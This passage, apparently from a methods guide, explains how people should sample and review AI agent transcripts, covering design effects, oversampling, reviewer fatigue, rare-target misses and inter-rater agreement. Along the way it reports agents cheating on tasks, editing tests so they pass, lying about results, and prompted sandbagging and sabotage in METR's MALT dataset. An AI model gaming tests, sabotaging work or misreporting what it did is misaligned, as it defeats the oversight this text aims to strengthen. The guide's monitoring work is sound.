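The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is often wrong for agents. In UK AISI's cybersecurity study, each model attempted each of 71 tasks ten times. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 of those transcripts, covering all ten attempts at each of five tasks, and a behaviour has a 1% prevalence overall. If the task alone determines whether the behaviour occurs, so that an agent does it in every attempt or in none, she has only five independent observations. Her chance of seeing no instance is then 0.99^5, or 95%, rather than the 61% that the formula gives for 50 transcripts.

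Real behaviour lies between these extremes, sometimes close to one of them. METR found that o3 cheated in six of 24 runs on one RE-Bench task, 12 of 28 on another and all 21 on a third. A reviewer who had read a few runs of the third task would have learned very little from the rest about how often o3 cheats on other tasks.

Statisticians describe the overlap with the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With m attempts per task, the variance of an estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

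design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that confidence intervals widen by a factor of its square root.

Nobody seems to have published ρ for misbehaviour in agents. The nearest figures are for whether answers were correct, and come from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), in which search agents answered the same questions up to 64 times. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level.

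If misbehaviour had a ρ of 0.3, ten attempts per task would give a design effect of 3.7. The reviewer's 50 transcripts would be equivalent to about 13.5 independent ones, and her confidence intervals would be nearly twice as wide. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour at a prevalence of 1% is best calculated with a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own rate. This model gives 81%, compared with 61% for 50 independent transcripts. Putting 13.5 into (1 − p)^n gives 87%, but Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance and not the chance of a zero.

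The remedy is to read more tasks and fewer attempts at each. Mustahsan and colleagues show why with a formula for the variance of an average over n tasks with T attempts each:

variance = (variance between tasks ÷ n) + (variance within tasks ÷ nT)

When the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, increasing the number of tasks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. They calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a 68% smaller standard error than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. The calculation uses a ratio of variances that they call typical, but that ratio implies a ρ of 0.83, higher than any they measured. Even at the lowest ρ they measured, 0.304, using more tasks would still reduce the standard error by 61%.

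Spreading the sample over more tasks takes longer because, at nine minutes to learn each task, 50 tasks take almost seven hours more than five. That adds a fifth to about 35 hours of reading, which seems worthwhile for anyone who wants to estimate a rate. Someone trying to understand why an agent fails at one particular task is better off reading all the attempts at that task instead.

Drawing at random from all 710 runs of one model avoids most of the problem of correlation between attempts at the same task. Fifty draws would cover about 37 of the 71 tasks, and the standard formulas for sampling from a fixed set of runs apply however similar the attempts are. The correlation still matters if the reviewer wants to generalize to tasks outside the 71.

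Published results don't always make clear what they count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. The OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at a single task, while the Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can go straight into the rule of three. Kaur gives an older example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reports four problem cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give the number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users.

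### Reading more of a rare group and weighting it back

A random sample contains few conversations of any rare type. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental-health crises, which make up 5% of conversations but matter greatly to the assessment, and recommend sampling these conversations at a higher rate. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten of them.

Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, 500 of them crises, and its reviewers read 100 crises and 100 others. They find a harmful reply in 12 of the crises and in one of the others. The raw share is 13 in 200, or 6.5%, which is much too high for the whole set because crises fill half the sample. To correct it, they weight each group's rate by the group's true share of conversations:

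prevalence = (0.05 × 12%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 1.55%

Each crisis transcript represents five conversations and each of the others represents 95, so the estimate is 12 × 5 + 1 × 95 = 155 harmful replies.

More than half of those 155 come from one transcript. If the reviewers had found no harmful reply among the ordinary conversations, the estimate would have been 0.6%, and if they had found two, it would have been 2.5%. Oversampling gives the crisis rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 if only ten crises were read. It also makes the overall rate slightly less precise than 200 random transcripts would, so the reason to choose it is to learn about crises.

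To set the weights, the company must also know how many crisis conversations there are before anyone reads them. If it identifies them by keyword, crises that users describe in other words fall into the large group, where each one the reviewers draw counts 95 times. Every conversation must have some chance of selection, because if the reviewers read only crises and complaints, no weighting can recover the rate in the rest.

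### How METR built MALT

METR's MALT dataset is large and carefully labelled, but three quarters of its transcripts were not manually reviewed. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks. Contractors and METR employees manually reviewed 2,690 of them, confirming 1,014 as benign and labelling 1,676 with at least one behaviour of interest. METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 are benign because it neither detected nor induced any such behaviour in them.

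METR collected the labelled cases in two ways. It searched its existing runs for anomalous scores and for keywords such as "cheating", "hack" and "fast path", and had models help with classification. A person then checked every case of reward hacking before including it. METR also told models to underperform or sabotage their work in various ways, which produced 1,505 of the 1,676 cases. The agent misbehaved without being told to in only the remaining 171.

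Because the search used anomalous scores and keywords, the dataset favors tasks where cheating shows in the score and agents that name what they are doing. Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem with keywords when they searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", then found clear refusals that contained none of them.

METR estimates that 6% of the unread transcripts, or about 490, are mislabelled. If each of those contains an undetected behaviour, they outnumber the 171 known natural cases by nearly three to one. METR derived the 6% from the reviewed runs, which weren't chosen at random, so the rate among the unread ones could be higher or lower.

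For the same reasons, METR warns that the frequency of labels in MALT is not a meaningful measure of base rates, or how often agents behave this way in ordinary operation. Labelled cases make up 62% of the reviewed transcripts and 15% of the whole dataset, but most come from runs in which METR prompted the behaviour. Without the prompted runs, the rate is 171 in 9,414, or 1.8%, assuming the unread transcripts contain no such behaviour. Adding the estimated 490 missed cases raises it to 7%. Even that figure would apply only to METR's mix of tasks and models, and some models are much more prone to cheating than others.

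None of this is a serious fault in MALT. METR built it to test automated monitors, which requires trustworthy examples more than a representative mixture, and reports the monitors' accuracy only on the reviewed part. Someone who wanted to estimate the rate in the unread part could read a random 300 of its 8,229 transcripts. If 6% is right, about 18 of them would contain a behaviour, which would put the true share between roughly 3% and 9%. At half an hour per transcript, the reading would take 150 hours.

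## How fatigue and rarity affect what reviewers notice

People tend to use "fatigue" for four different causes of such misses. Attention can decline the longer someone works without a break. People also miss a larger share of cases when cases are rare, even if they are well rested. A reviewer with a long queue may take shortcuts to finish it, such as skimming tool outputs. And violent or abusive content can upset her, so that she avoids reading it closely. These causes need different remedies. A half-hour break might restore her attention, but it won't prevent her from missing test-editing agents because they are rare.

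No one seems to have published measurements of these effects in people reading agent transcripts. There is little evidence even for simpler labelling work. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models annotator fatigue but, for lack of data, assumes that it begins after 50 annotations. Most existing experiments used clock hands, X-rays or short texts, so their results may not apply to someone reading a 10,000-word transcript.

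### Two reasons for missing a case

A reviewer can fail to flag an edited test because it looked like any other edit, or because she had doubts but decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons.

Suppose that each transcript leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Across honest runs the levels form a bell curve, and across runs that contain the behaviour they form a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher. The curves overlap, because some honest runs look odd and some cheating looks routine. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The reviewer flags a transcript when her suspicion passes a threshold. The criterion, c, is the height of that threshold above the midpoint between the curves, so a positive c means that she is reluctant to flag. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard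 bell curve that lies below x, then:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate is the same thing as sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity. Here are three reviewers:

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and unbiased | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to flag | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Less able to tell the runs apart | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

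The last two miss equally many cases, so a team can't tell which problem it has unless it counts false alarms as well as misses.

A reviewer's reluctance to flag transcripts can be reasonable. In 1,000 transcripts with ten real cases, moving c from 0 to 0.5 means she misses one or two more cases but raises about 90 fewer false alarms. If she only wanted to make as few errors as possible, she should be far more reluctant. Her best criterion would be c = ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′, which is 2.3 at a prevalence p of 1%, and she would find only one of the ten cases. A c of 0 would be best only if she considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that wants its reviewers to catch rare behaviour should therefore tell them how many false alarms it will accept per case found.

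### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers on submarine patrol missed more signals the longer they had been watching. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report whenever it jumped two steps. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

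In later laboratory work, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. A 10,000-word transcript takes 42 minutes to read, so if the same decline occurs during reading, a reviewer would reach her lowest performance before finishing her first transcript.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower discriminability, d′) or more reluctant to respond (a higher criterion, c). Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed a loss of discriminability, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. Critics reply that many of the tasks were so easy that people made almost no false alarms. Greater reluctance should lower both hits and false alarms, but a false-alarm rate near zero can't fall much further. For example, if d′ is 4 and c rises from 1 to 1.5, hits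 fall from 84% to 69% while false alarms fall from 0.13% to 0.02%. Someone who measured false alarms on 200 clean items before and after that rise would probably see none either time, and would wrongly conclude that d′ had dropped.

One group of critics tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. Some people also saw a few words for other animals, which served as lures they could mistake for targets. When the researchers compared responses to targets with responses to lures, the reluctance remained but the loss of discriminability disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can produce a spurious loss, but they think it goes too far to dismiss the loss in every kind of task.

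Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that people stop looking for a while. This probably matches transcript reading most closely. A reviewer who scrolls past 300 lines of tool output can't catch an edited test there or mistakenly flag an innocent edit, so her hits and false alarms both fall.

### Work in which people didn't get worse

The largest study of people doing their real jobs found no clear decline in performance. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts during routine screening in England. As experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected didn't measurably change. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer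 false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The same pattern appeared when two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, so it wasn't simply due to differences between early and late cases.

The result still allows for a small decline. For every five additional women, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, that compounds to a fall of about 4%, though the data are compatible with anything from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar, statistically significant fall of 5% in detected cancers over the first 100 women, along with a 19% fall in false alarms.

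In both countries, the experts probably became more reluctant to recall women as they went along. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that this does little harm when readers start out recalling many women with minimal signs of cancer, because a stricter reader stops recalling those women first.

The English experts also chose when to take breaks, so they could stop when their attention slipped. This makes the study weak evidence about contractors who have to read transcripts for eight hours. Being able to choose when to rest may matter more than session length. In a study of airport screeners, people who could work for up to 60 minutes and rest when they liked found as many simulated threats as people working the usual 20-minute sessions.

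*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed a fair number of signals throughout.

Two studies of online work also found no decline over time. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports that crowd workers' quality stayed consistent for as long as they kept at a task, although workers can leave whenever they get bored. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people compared pairs of documents and picked the one they thought a human had written. Their judgements were no different in the last third of a session than in the first. But they favoured one group of documents over the other by only 54% to 46%, so a decline would have been hard to see.

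### Labelling text for weeks

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, report what looks like a clear case of fatigue. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral and so on. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to as much as 1.9, which the researchers take as a sign that two of the students were labelling without much thought.

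The run lengths are weak evidence. If tweets with the finished dataset's mix of labels came in random order, runs would average about 1.6, so 1.9 isn't far from chance. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for the difference. Speed doesn't explain the drop in agreement, because most of the speedup came by the second batch, while agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth.

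Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to scheduling, since the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines that spread the work out. But the students were supposed to work independently, and on 901 tweets all three submitted a label within the same minute. If they sat together and talked, the early agreement was too high, and the later fall may only mean that they had started to work alone.

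*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) has a better design for detecting drift. Two annotators marked which uses of a figure of speech in research papers they found annoying. They saw the items in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave 61 of the repeats the same label as before and the other 67, and the changes into and out of "annoying" roughly balanced. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, but it jumped between two batches that the annotators labelled on different days and stayed flat within each. Fatigue over a session would have changed the rate within a batch, so the jump could instead reflect a change of mood or standard from one day to the next.

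### Rare cases are easier to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered, X-ray-like pictures. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If transcript reviewers also missed 30% of cases at 1% prevalence, they would have to read 427 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, rather than the 299 needed if they missed none.

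Searchers miss rare targets mostly because they become more reluctant to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers' criterion for reporting a target was much stricter when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.80. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d′, differed by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professional searchers weren't reliably different from novices. The 1.80 may be somewhat inflated, because smaller studies reported larger effects. Searchers can also stop looking at a picture sooner when they expect to find nothing, much as a transcript reviewer does when skimming.

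How often people find a particular kind of target seems to depend on how often that kind appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport security game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is worrying for a codebook with a dozen behaviours, because a reviewer who finds plenty of refusals might still miss a deleted database if she has hardly ever seen one.

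Rarity doesn't always cause misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity on misses, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argue that many misses are hasty button presses, and they found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer. A reviewer who has spent 40 minutes on a transcript isn't making that kind of hasty error, but someone clicking through short excerpts might.

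Rarity can also make people flag too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to put borderline items in it that they would previously have left out. Transcript reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so they may do the same. After 50 honest runs, a harmless cleanup of a test file could start to look like tampering. Written examples of borderline cases in the codebook would give reviewers a fixed standard for comparison.

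### How well these findings apply to transcripts

The findings on declining attention probably apply only loosely to transcript review. *Readability Research* (2021) lists the conditions that produce a vigilance decrement as simple stimuli, a fast pace and few targets. Transcripts have few targets, but they are complicated and the reader sets the pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in classic vigilance experiments are also brief, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays available, but that helps only if the reviewer scrolls back.

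The findings on rare targets are more likely to carry over to transcript review, because they come from many kinds of search, including ones where the picture stays up until the searcher decides. But those searchers were looking for a shape or an object. An agent that lies about its results may write an ordinary sentence, which the reviewer can recognise as a lie only by remembering what happened 30 steps earlier. Nobody knows how rarity affects this kind of judgement. It is reasonable to expect reviewers to miss more when problems are rare, but it would be unwise to assume that the 30% figure applies.

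### Shortcuts and distress

Reviewers may take shortcuts even when they are alert, because they have more transcripts than time or earn a flat fee per transcript. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) compared how well experts and paid crowd workers judged whether social-network profiles were fake. Both groups sped up as they went on. The experts stayed as accurate as before, while the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall.

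People get faster with practice, so speed alone can't show that someone is cutting corners. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports an initial drop in labelling time over roughly the first 25 tweets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that a more specific warning sign is review time that doesn't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. That paper is about people who supervise agents and approve their actions, not people who read finished transcripts. The sign would still be useful here, because a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a 5,000-word transcript and the same time on a 20,000-word one must be skipping a lot of the longer one.

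None of the experiments above measured distress, so this paragraph is based on reasoning rather than evidence. Distress depends more on what a transcript contains than on how long the reviewer has been working. It could make her hurry through a conversation about suicide before she is tired, then read the next refund dispute with full attention. It could also outlast the session, so that a 20-minute break won't help much. Distress also harms the reviewer, even if her labels stay accurate.

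Oversampling mental-health crises, as in the earlier example, makes reviewers read ten times as many of them. A team that oversamples could divide those conversations among more people, tell reviewers in advance what they contain, and let reviewers decline them. It should record who declined which conversations, because any that everyone declines will otherwise be missing from the estimate.

### What might help

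Laboratory work supports taking breaks, but strict limits on session length have much less support. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read without interruption for as long as they choose, partly because false alarms were highest just after a break. For transcripts, a sensible rule is to let reviewers rest when they like and to avoid daily quotas that discourage breaks. A break in the middle of a long transcript might do more harm than good if the reviewer forgets what the agent was doing.

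Random reading order spreads any decline in a reviewer's alertness evenly over the things a team wants to compare, though it doesn't prevent the decline. If a reviewer reads all of one model's runs in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, her tiredness can look like a difference between the models. Reading all the attempts at a task together saves time, so a reasonable compromise is to shuffle the order of the tasks and then shuffle the models' runs within each task.

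If two people read the same transcripts in different orders, they should not both be tired at the same point. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* set out a trial of this idea, in which the second expert read each batch of mammograms in a different order from the first. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that this made no difference in short sessions. Detection did not measurably decline, so changing the order had little to correct.

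Teams can also put known positive cases in the queue, as many airports do by projecting fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. When 50 displays that all contained a T were added to a block of 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

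When all the planted displays contained one kind of target, people got better at finding that kind but not the other. A team that plants transcripts in which an agent edits tests should therefore expect to catch more edited tests, but not more deleted databases. Planting 50 transcripts of 10,000 words each would also add 35 hours of reading. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

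The better reason to plant known cases is to measure sensitivity. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted cases, her sensitivity for that kind of case is about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%. The team must leave the planted cases out when it estimates prevalence. Real cases from earlier reviews are the best ones to plant, because an agent that was told to cheat may do it more obviously than one that cheats on its own.

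Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but immediate feedback on every item worsens the problem with rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that people's shift towards being reluctant to report a target was larger with such feedback, probably because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. The only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues concluded that the higher apparent prevalence mattered in their own experiments, not the feedback. For transcripts, this suggests telling reviewers about the planted cases they missed but not about each clean transcript they got right.

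Rotation between tasks has the least evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes it for people who supervise agents but does not measure its effect. A change of task might restore attention, as Mackworth's telephone call did, but the reviewer would also have to learn the new task, which would take perhaps nine minutes each time.

### How to test for fatigue

To test for fatigue, a team needs transcripts whose correct labels it knows, some with the behaviour and some without. It mixes these into the queue at random and records when each reviewer starts, finishes and takes a break. The simplest analysis is a logistic regression that predicts errors from the number of transcripts a reviewer has read since her last break. The team should run it separately for misses and false alarms, because a reviewer who becomes more reluctant to flag transcripts misses more cases but raises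 fewer false alarms, and these changes can cancel out in the total error rate.

A single regression can estimate both parts of signal detection theory:

z(chance of a flag) = −(c₀ + c₁t) + (d₀ + d₁t)x

Here z is the inverse of Φ, t is the number of hours since the last break, and x is +½ for a transcript that contains the behaviour and −½ for one that doesn't. At t = 0, this gives the same hit and false-alarm rates as the earlier formulas, with c₀ as the criterion and d₀ as d′. A positive c₁ means that the reviewer becomes more reluctant to report the behaviour as time passes, and a negative d₁ means that she gets worse at telling the two kinds of transcript apart.

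The regression should also include the reviewer's identity, since some people are always stricter than others, along with the day, the transcript's length and the number of transcripts the reviewer has read in total. Without that last variable, improvement from practice could hide the effect of fatigue. Reviewers who choose long sessions may be unusually quick or resilient, which could distort the results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their analysis on only the sessions that reached a given length. A single transcript can take longer to read than the whole decline takes in a laboratory experiment, so the team should also check whether reviewers miss more cases in the later parts of each transcript.

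A small team will struggle to get a clear answer. Suppose the hit rate falls from 84% in the first half of each session to 69% in the second. The team needs about 120 known positive cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level. Reading those 240 transcripts at 42 minutes each would take 168 hours, before counting any clean ones. The team could instead place short excerpts between the ordinary transcripts. If an excerpt takes five minutes, 240 of them take 20 hours, which several reviewers can share. Excerpts show how alert a reviewer is at that point in the session, but not whether she would have kept reading closely through the 9,000 words before the edit.

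## Why reviewers disagree and how agreement is measured

A test for fatigue needs known correct labels. These usually come from people, and even two rested, careful people can label the same transcript differently.

Suppose Maya and Tom each read the currency-converter run, in which the agent changed a test's expected value from 10.00 to 10.01. Their codebook has a label for "improper changes to tests". Maya applies it and Tom doesn't.

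### Five explanations for one disagreement

The simplest explanation is that Tom never saw the edit. It changed only one line, and the agent's last message gives no hint of it. This kind of disagreement has a right answer, and if Maya wrote down the message number, she can settle it in a minute by showing Tom the line. Experts overlook details too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a run in which a web-browsing agent had to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot. The agent opened one with a phone screenshot, and a human annotator marked the run as a success.

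Tom may instead have seen the edit and understood the definition differently. If he takes "improper" to mean "concealed", he could argue that the agent wrote openly in its reasoning that the rounding rule was unclear. People can share a written rule for a long time without noticing that they disagree about what it means. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade the output of a language model that extracted names from tweets. All nine had a rule against hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that a tweet with "#Nike" should not produce the name Nike at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. Broader concepts are even harder to agree on. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann notes that people struggle to agree on a definition of sycophancy (roughly, telling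 users what they want to hear).

Expertise could also explain the disagreement. Tom may have worked on payment software and know that this kind of conversion always rounds up, so 10.01 is correct and the original test was wrong. In that case, adding three more reviewers without his background would only outvote him.

Maya and Tom could also agree about everything in the transcript but use different thresholds for flagging a problem. Suppose both think it 60% likely that the edit was improper. Maya flags anything more likely than not, while Tom flags only what he would be willing to defend in front of the agent's developers. In signal detection theory, this threshold is called the criterion. Researchers use the term "reviewer severity" for a reviewer's tendency to be consistently stricter or more lenient than colleagues.

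Finally, Tom's standard may have changed. On Monday he might have flagged the same edit, but by Thursday he has read a dozen runs in which agents deleted whole test files, and one changed digit looks minor. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of their nine developers wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a reviewer's standard can change even when the labels are consistent.

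Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. That is plausible for agents, since new models keep doing new things, but the study can't show it because the sessions were short and everyone graded the same kind of brief output.

People also disagree with themselves, because their standards drift and their attention lapses. The two annotators who marked annoying figures of speech in research papers, for example, changed about a fifth of their labels when they were unknowingly shown the same items again. Two different people are unlikely to agree much more often than that on a similar task.

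### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Now suppose that Maya and Tom both read 1,000 transcripts. Each flags 20, and they have ten flags in common.

| | Tom flagged | Tom did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya flagged | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Maya did not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts that Maya and Tom labeled the same way, which is (10 + 970) ÷ 1,000, or 98%. The figure is high even though each reviewer flagged only half of the transcripts that the other flagged. If Tom had flagged nothing, he would still have agreed with Maya on 98% of the transcripts.

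Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

"Chance" here means that each person keeps their own rate of flagging but picks transcripts at random. Two people who each flag 2% would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of transcripts, so

κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

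A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If Tom had flagged nothing, kappa would be 0, which would reflect his contribution much more accurately than the 98% agreement rate.

Krippendorff's alpha, written α, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the pool of all reviewers' labels differ. Maya and Tom's pool has 2,000 labels, 40 of them flags, so their expected disagreement is 3.92%. They actually disagreed on 2% of transcripts, so alpha is also 0.49.

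The choice between kappa and alpha hardly matters when two reviewers flag at the same rate. Alpha is better suited to messier data because it works with any number of reviewers, allows for transcripts that some of them skipped, and can handle ordered scales, where 1 against 2 should count as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. It also treats a difference in flagging rates as disagreement, while kappa partly discounts that difference by taking each reviewer's own rate as given.

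A third statistic, positive agreement, is easier to explain to decision-makers. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both reviewers, here 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. It excludes the 970 transcripts that neither reviewer flagged, which make raw agreement so high.

### Why rare behaviours cause trouble

Kappa corrects for chance, but it still depends on how common the behaviour is. Take two reviewers who each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and who make their mistakes independently. Their skill is the same in every row of this table:

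| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 78% |
| 10% | 93% | 0.62 | 66% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 | 24% |

As the behaviour becomes rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa eventually falls sharply. In 1,000 transcripts at 1% prevalence, each reviewer flags eight of the ten real cases but also raises about 20 false alarms, mostly on transcripts the other reviewer did not flag. A team that required a kappa of 0.6 would accept these reviewers at 10% prevalence and reject them at 1%. For the same reason, kappas of 0.8 and 0.4 on two datasets do not show that the first had more careful annotators.

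Rare behaviours also make kappa imprecise. Even with 1,000 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Maya and Tom's kappa of 0.49 runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.68, because the estimate depends on 30 flagged transcripts. In a batch of 50, they might well flag nothing, and kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The best protection is to publish the four counts in the two-by-two table, so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

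None of the statistics measures accuracy. If all 30 transcripts that Maya or Tom flagged are real cases, the overlap arithmetic used for METR's two searches implies around 40 cases in total, including ten that both reviewers missed. If only the ten transcripts that both flagged are real cases, each reviewer raised ten false alarms. Kappa is 0.49 either way, and only rechecking the transcripts can show which is true.

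### Agreement in datasets of agent transcripts

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent failures, has a high kappa of 0.88. It sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups, and is based on an analysis of seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. The taxonomy was revised through repeated agreement studies, so the 0.88 came after discussion of what the labels mean. It reflects agreement among people who helped work out the definitions. A new reviewer who has only the written codebook might do considerably worse.

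*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. Six researchers who work on such agents answered three yes-or-no questions about the runs: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. They could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, and they discussed disagreements until they had a clear label.

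Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label only one agent's runs on one of the five benchmarks, at most 100 runs. The two annotators agreed about success on 89.3% of them. Lù and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated this before or after discussion. Discussion until everyone agreed would have raised the figure to 100%, so it probably includes some unsettled disagreements.

Lù and colleagues report no kappa, but one can be estimated from the 89.3% raw agreement on success. Experts judged about 42% of that agent's runs successful. If both annotators had roughly that rate, chance agreement would be 51% and kappa about 0.78, which is good. The same raw agreement on side effects would give a kappa of only 0.12, because side effects were rare. The detection rates published for automated judges imply that experts found them in about 72 of 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. Lù and colleagues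 published no agreement figure for side effects or repetition, so the good agreement on success can't be assumed for the other two labels.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports the only check on the success labels, and it was partial. An expert rechecked 30 random runs from among the best-looking successes in the dataset and rejected eight, or 27% (95% confidence interval 12% to 46%). The original double labelling implies a rejection rate of about 13%, if the two annotators' disagreements went equally in both directions. With so few runs rechecked, the two figures are just about compatible. The recheck was also one person's opinion against another's, so some of the eight may have been successes.

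For the Who&When dataset, Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave each run only one initial label, which avoided early disagreement but left no independent agreement to measure. Each annotator marked which of their own labels were uncertain, and the group discussed only those until it reached a consensus. This used discussion time efficiently, but only the later cross-checking could catch mistakes that annotators were confident about.

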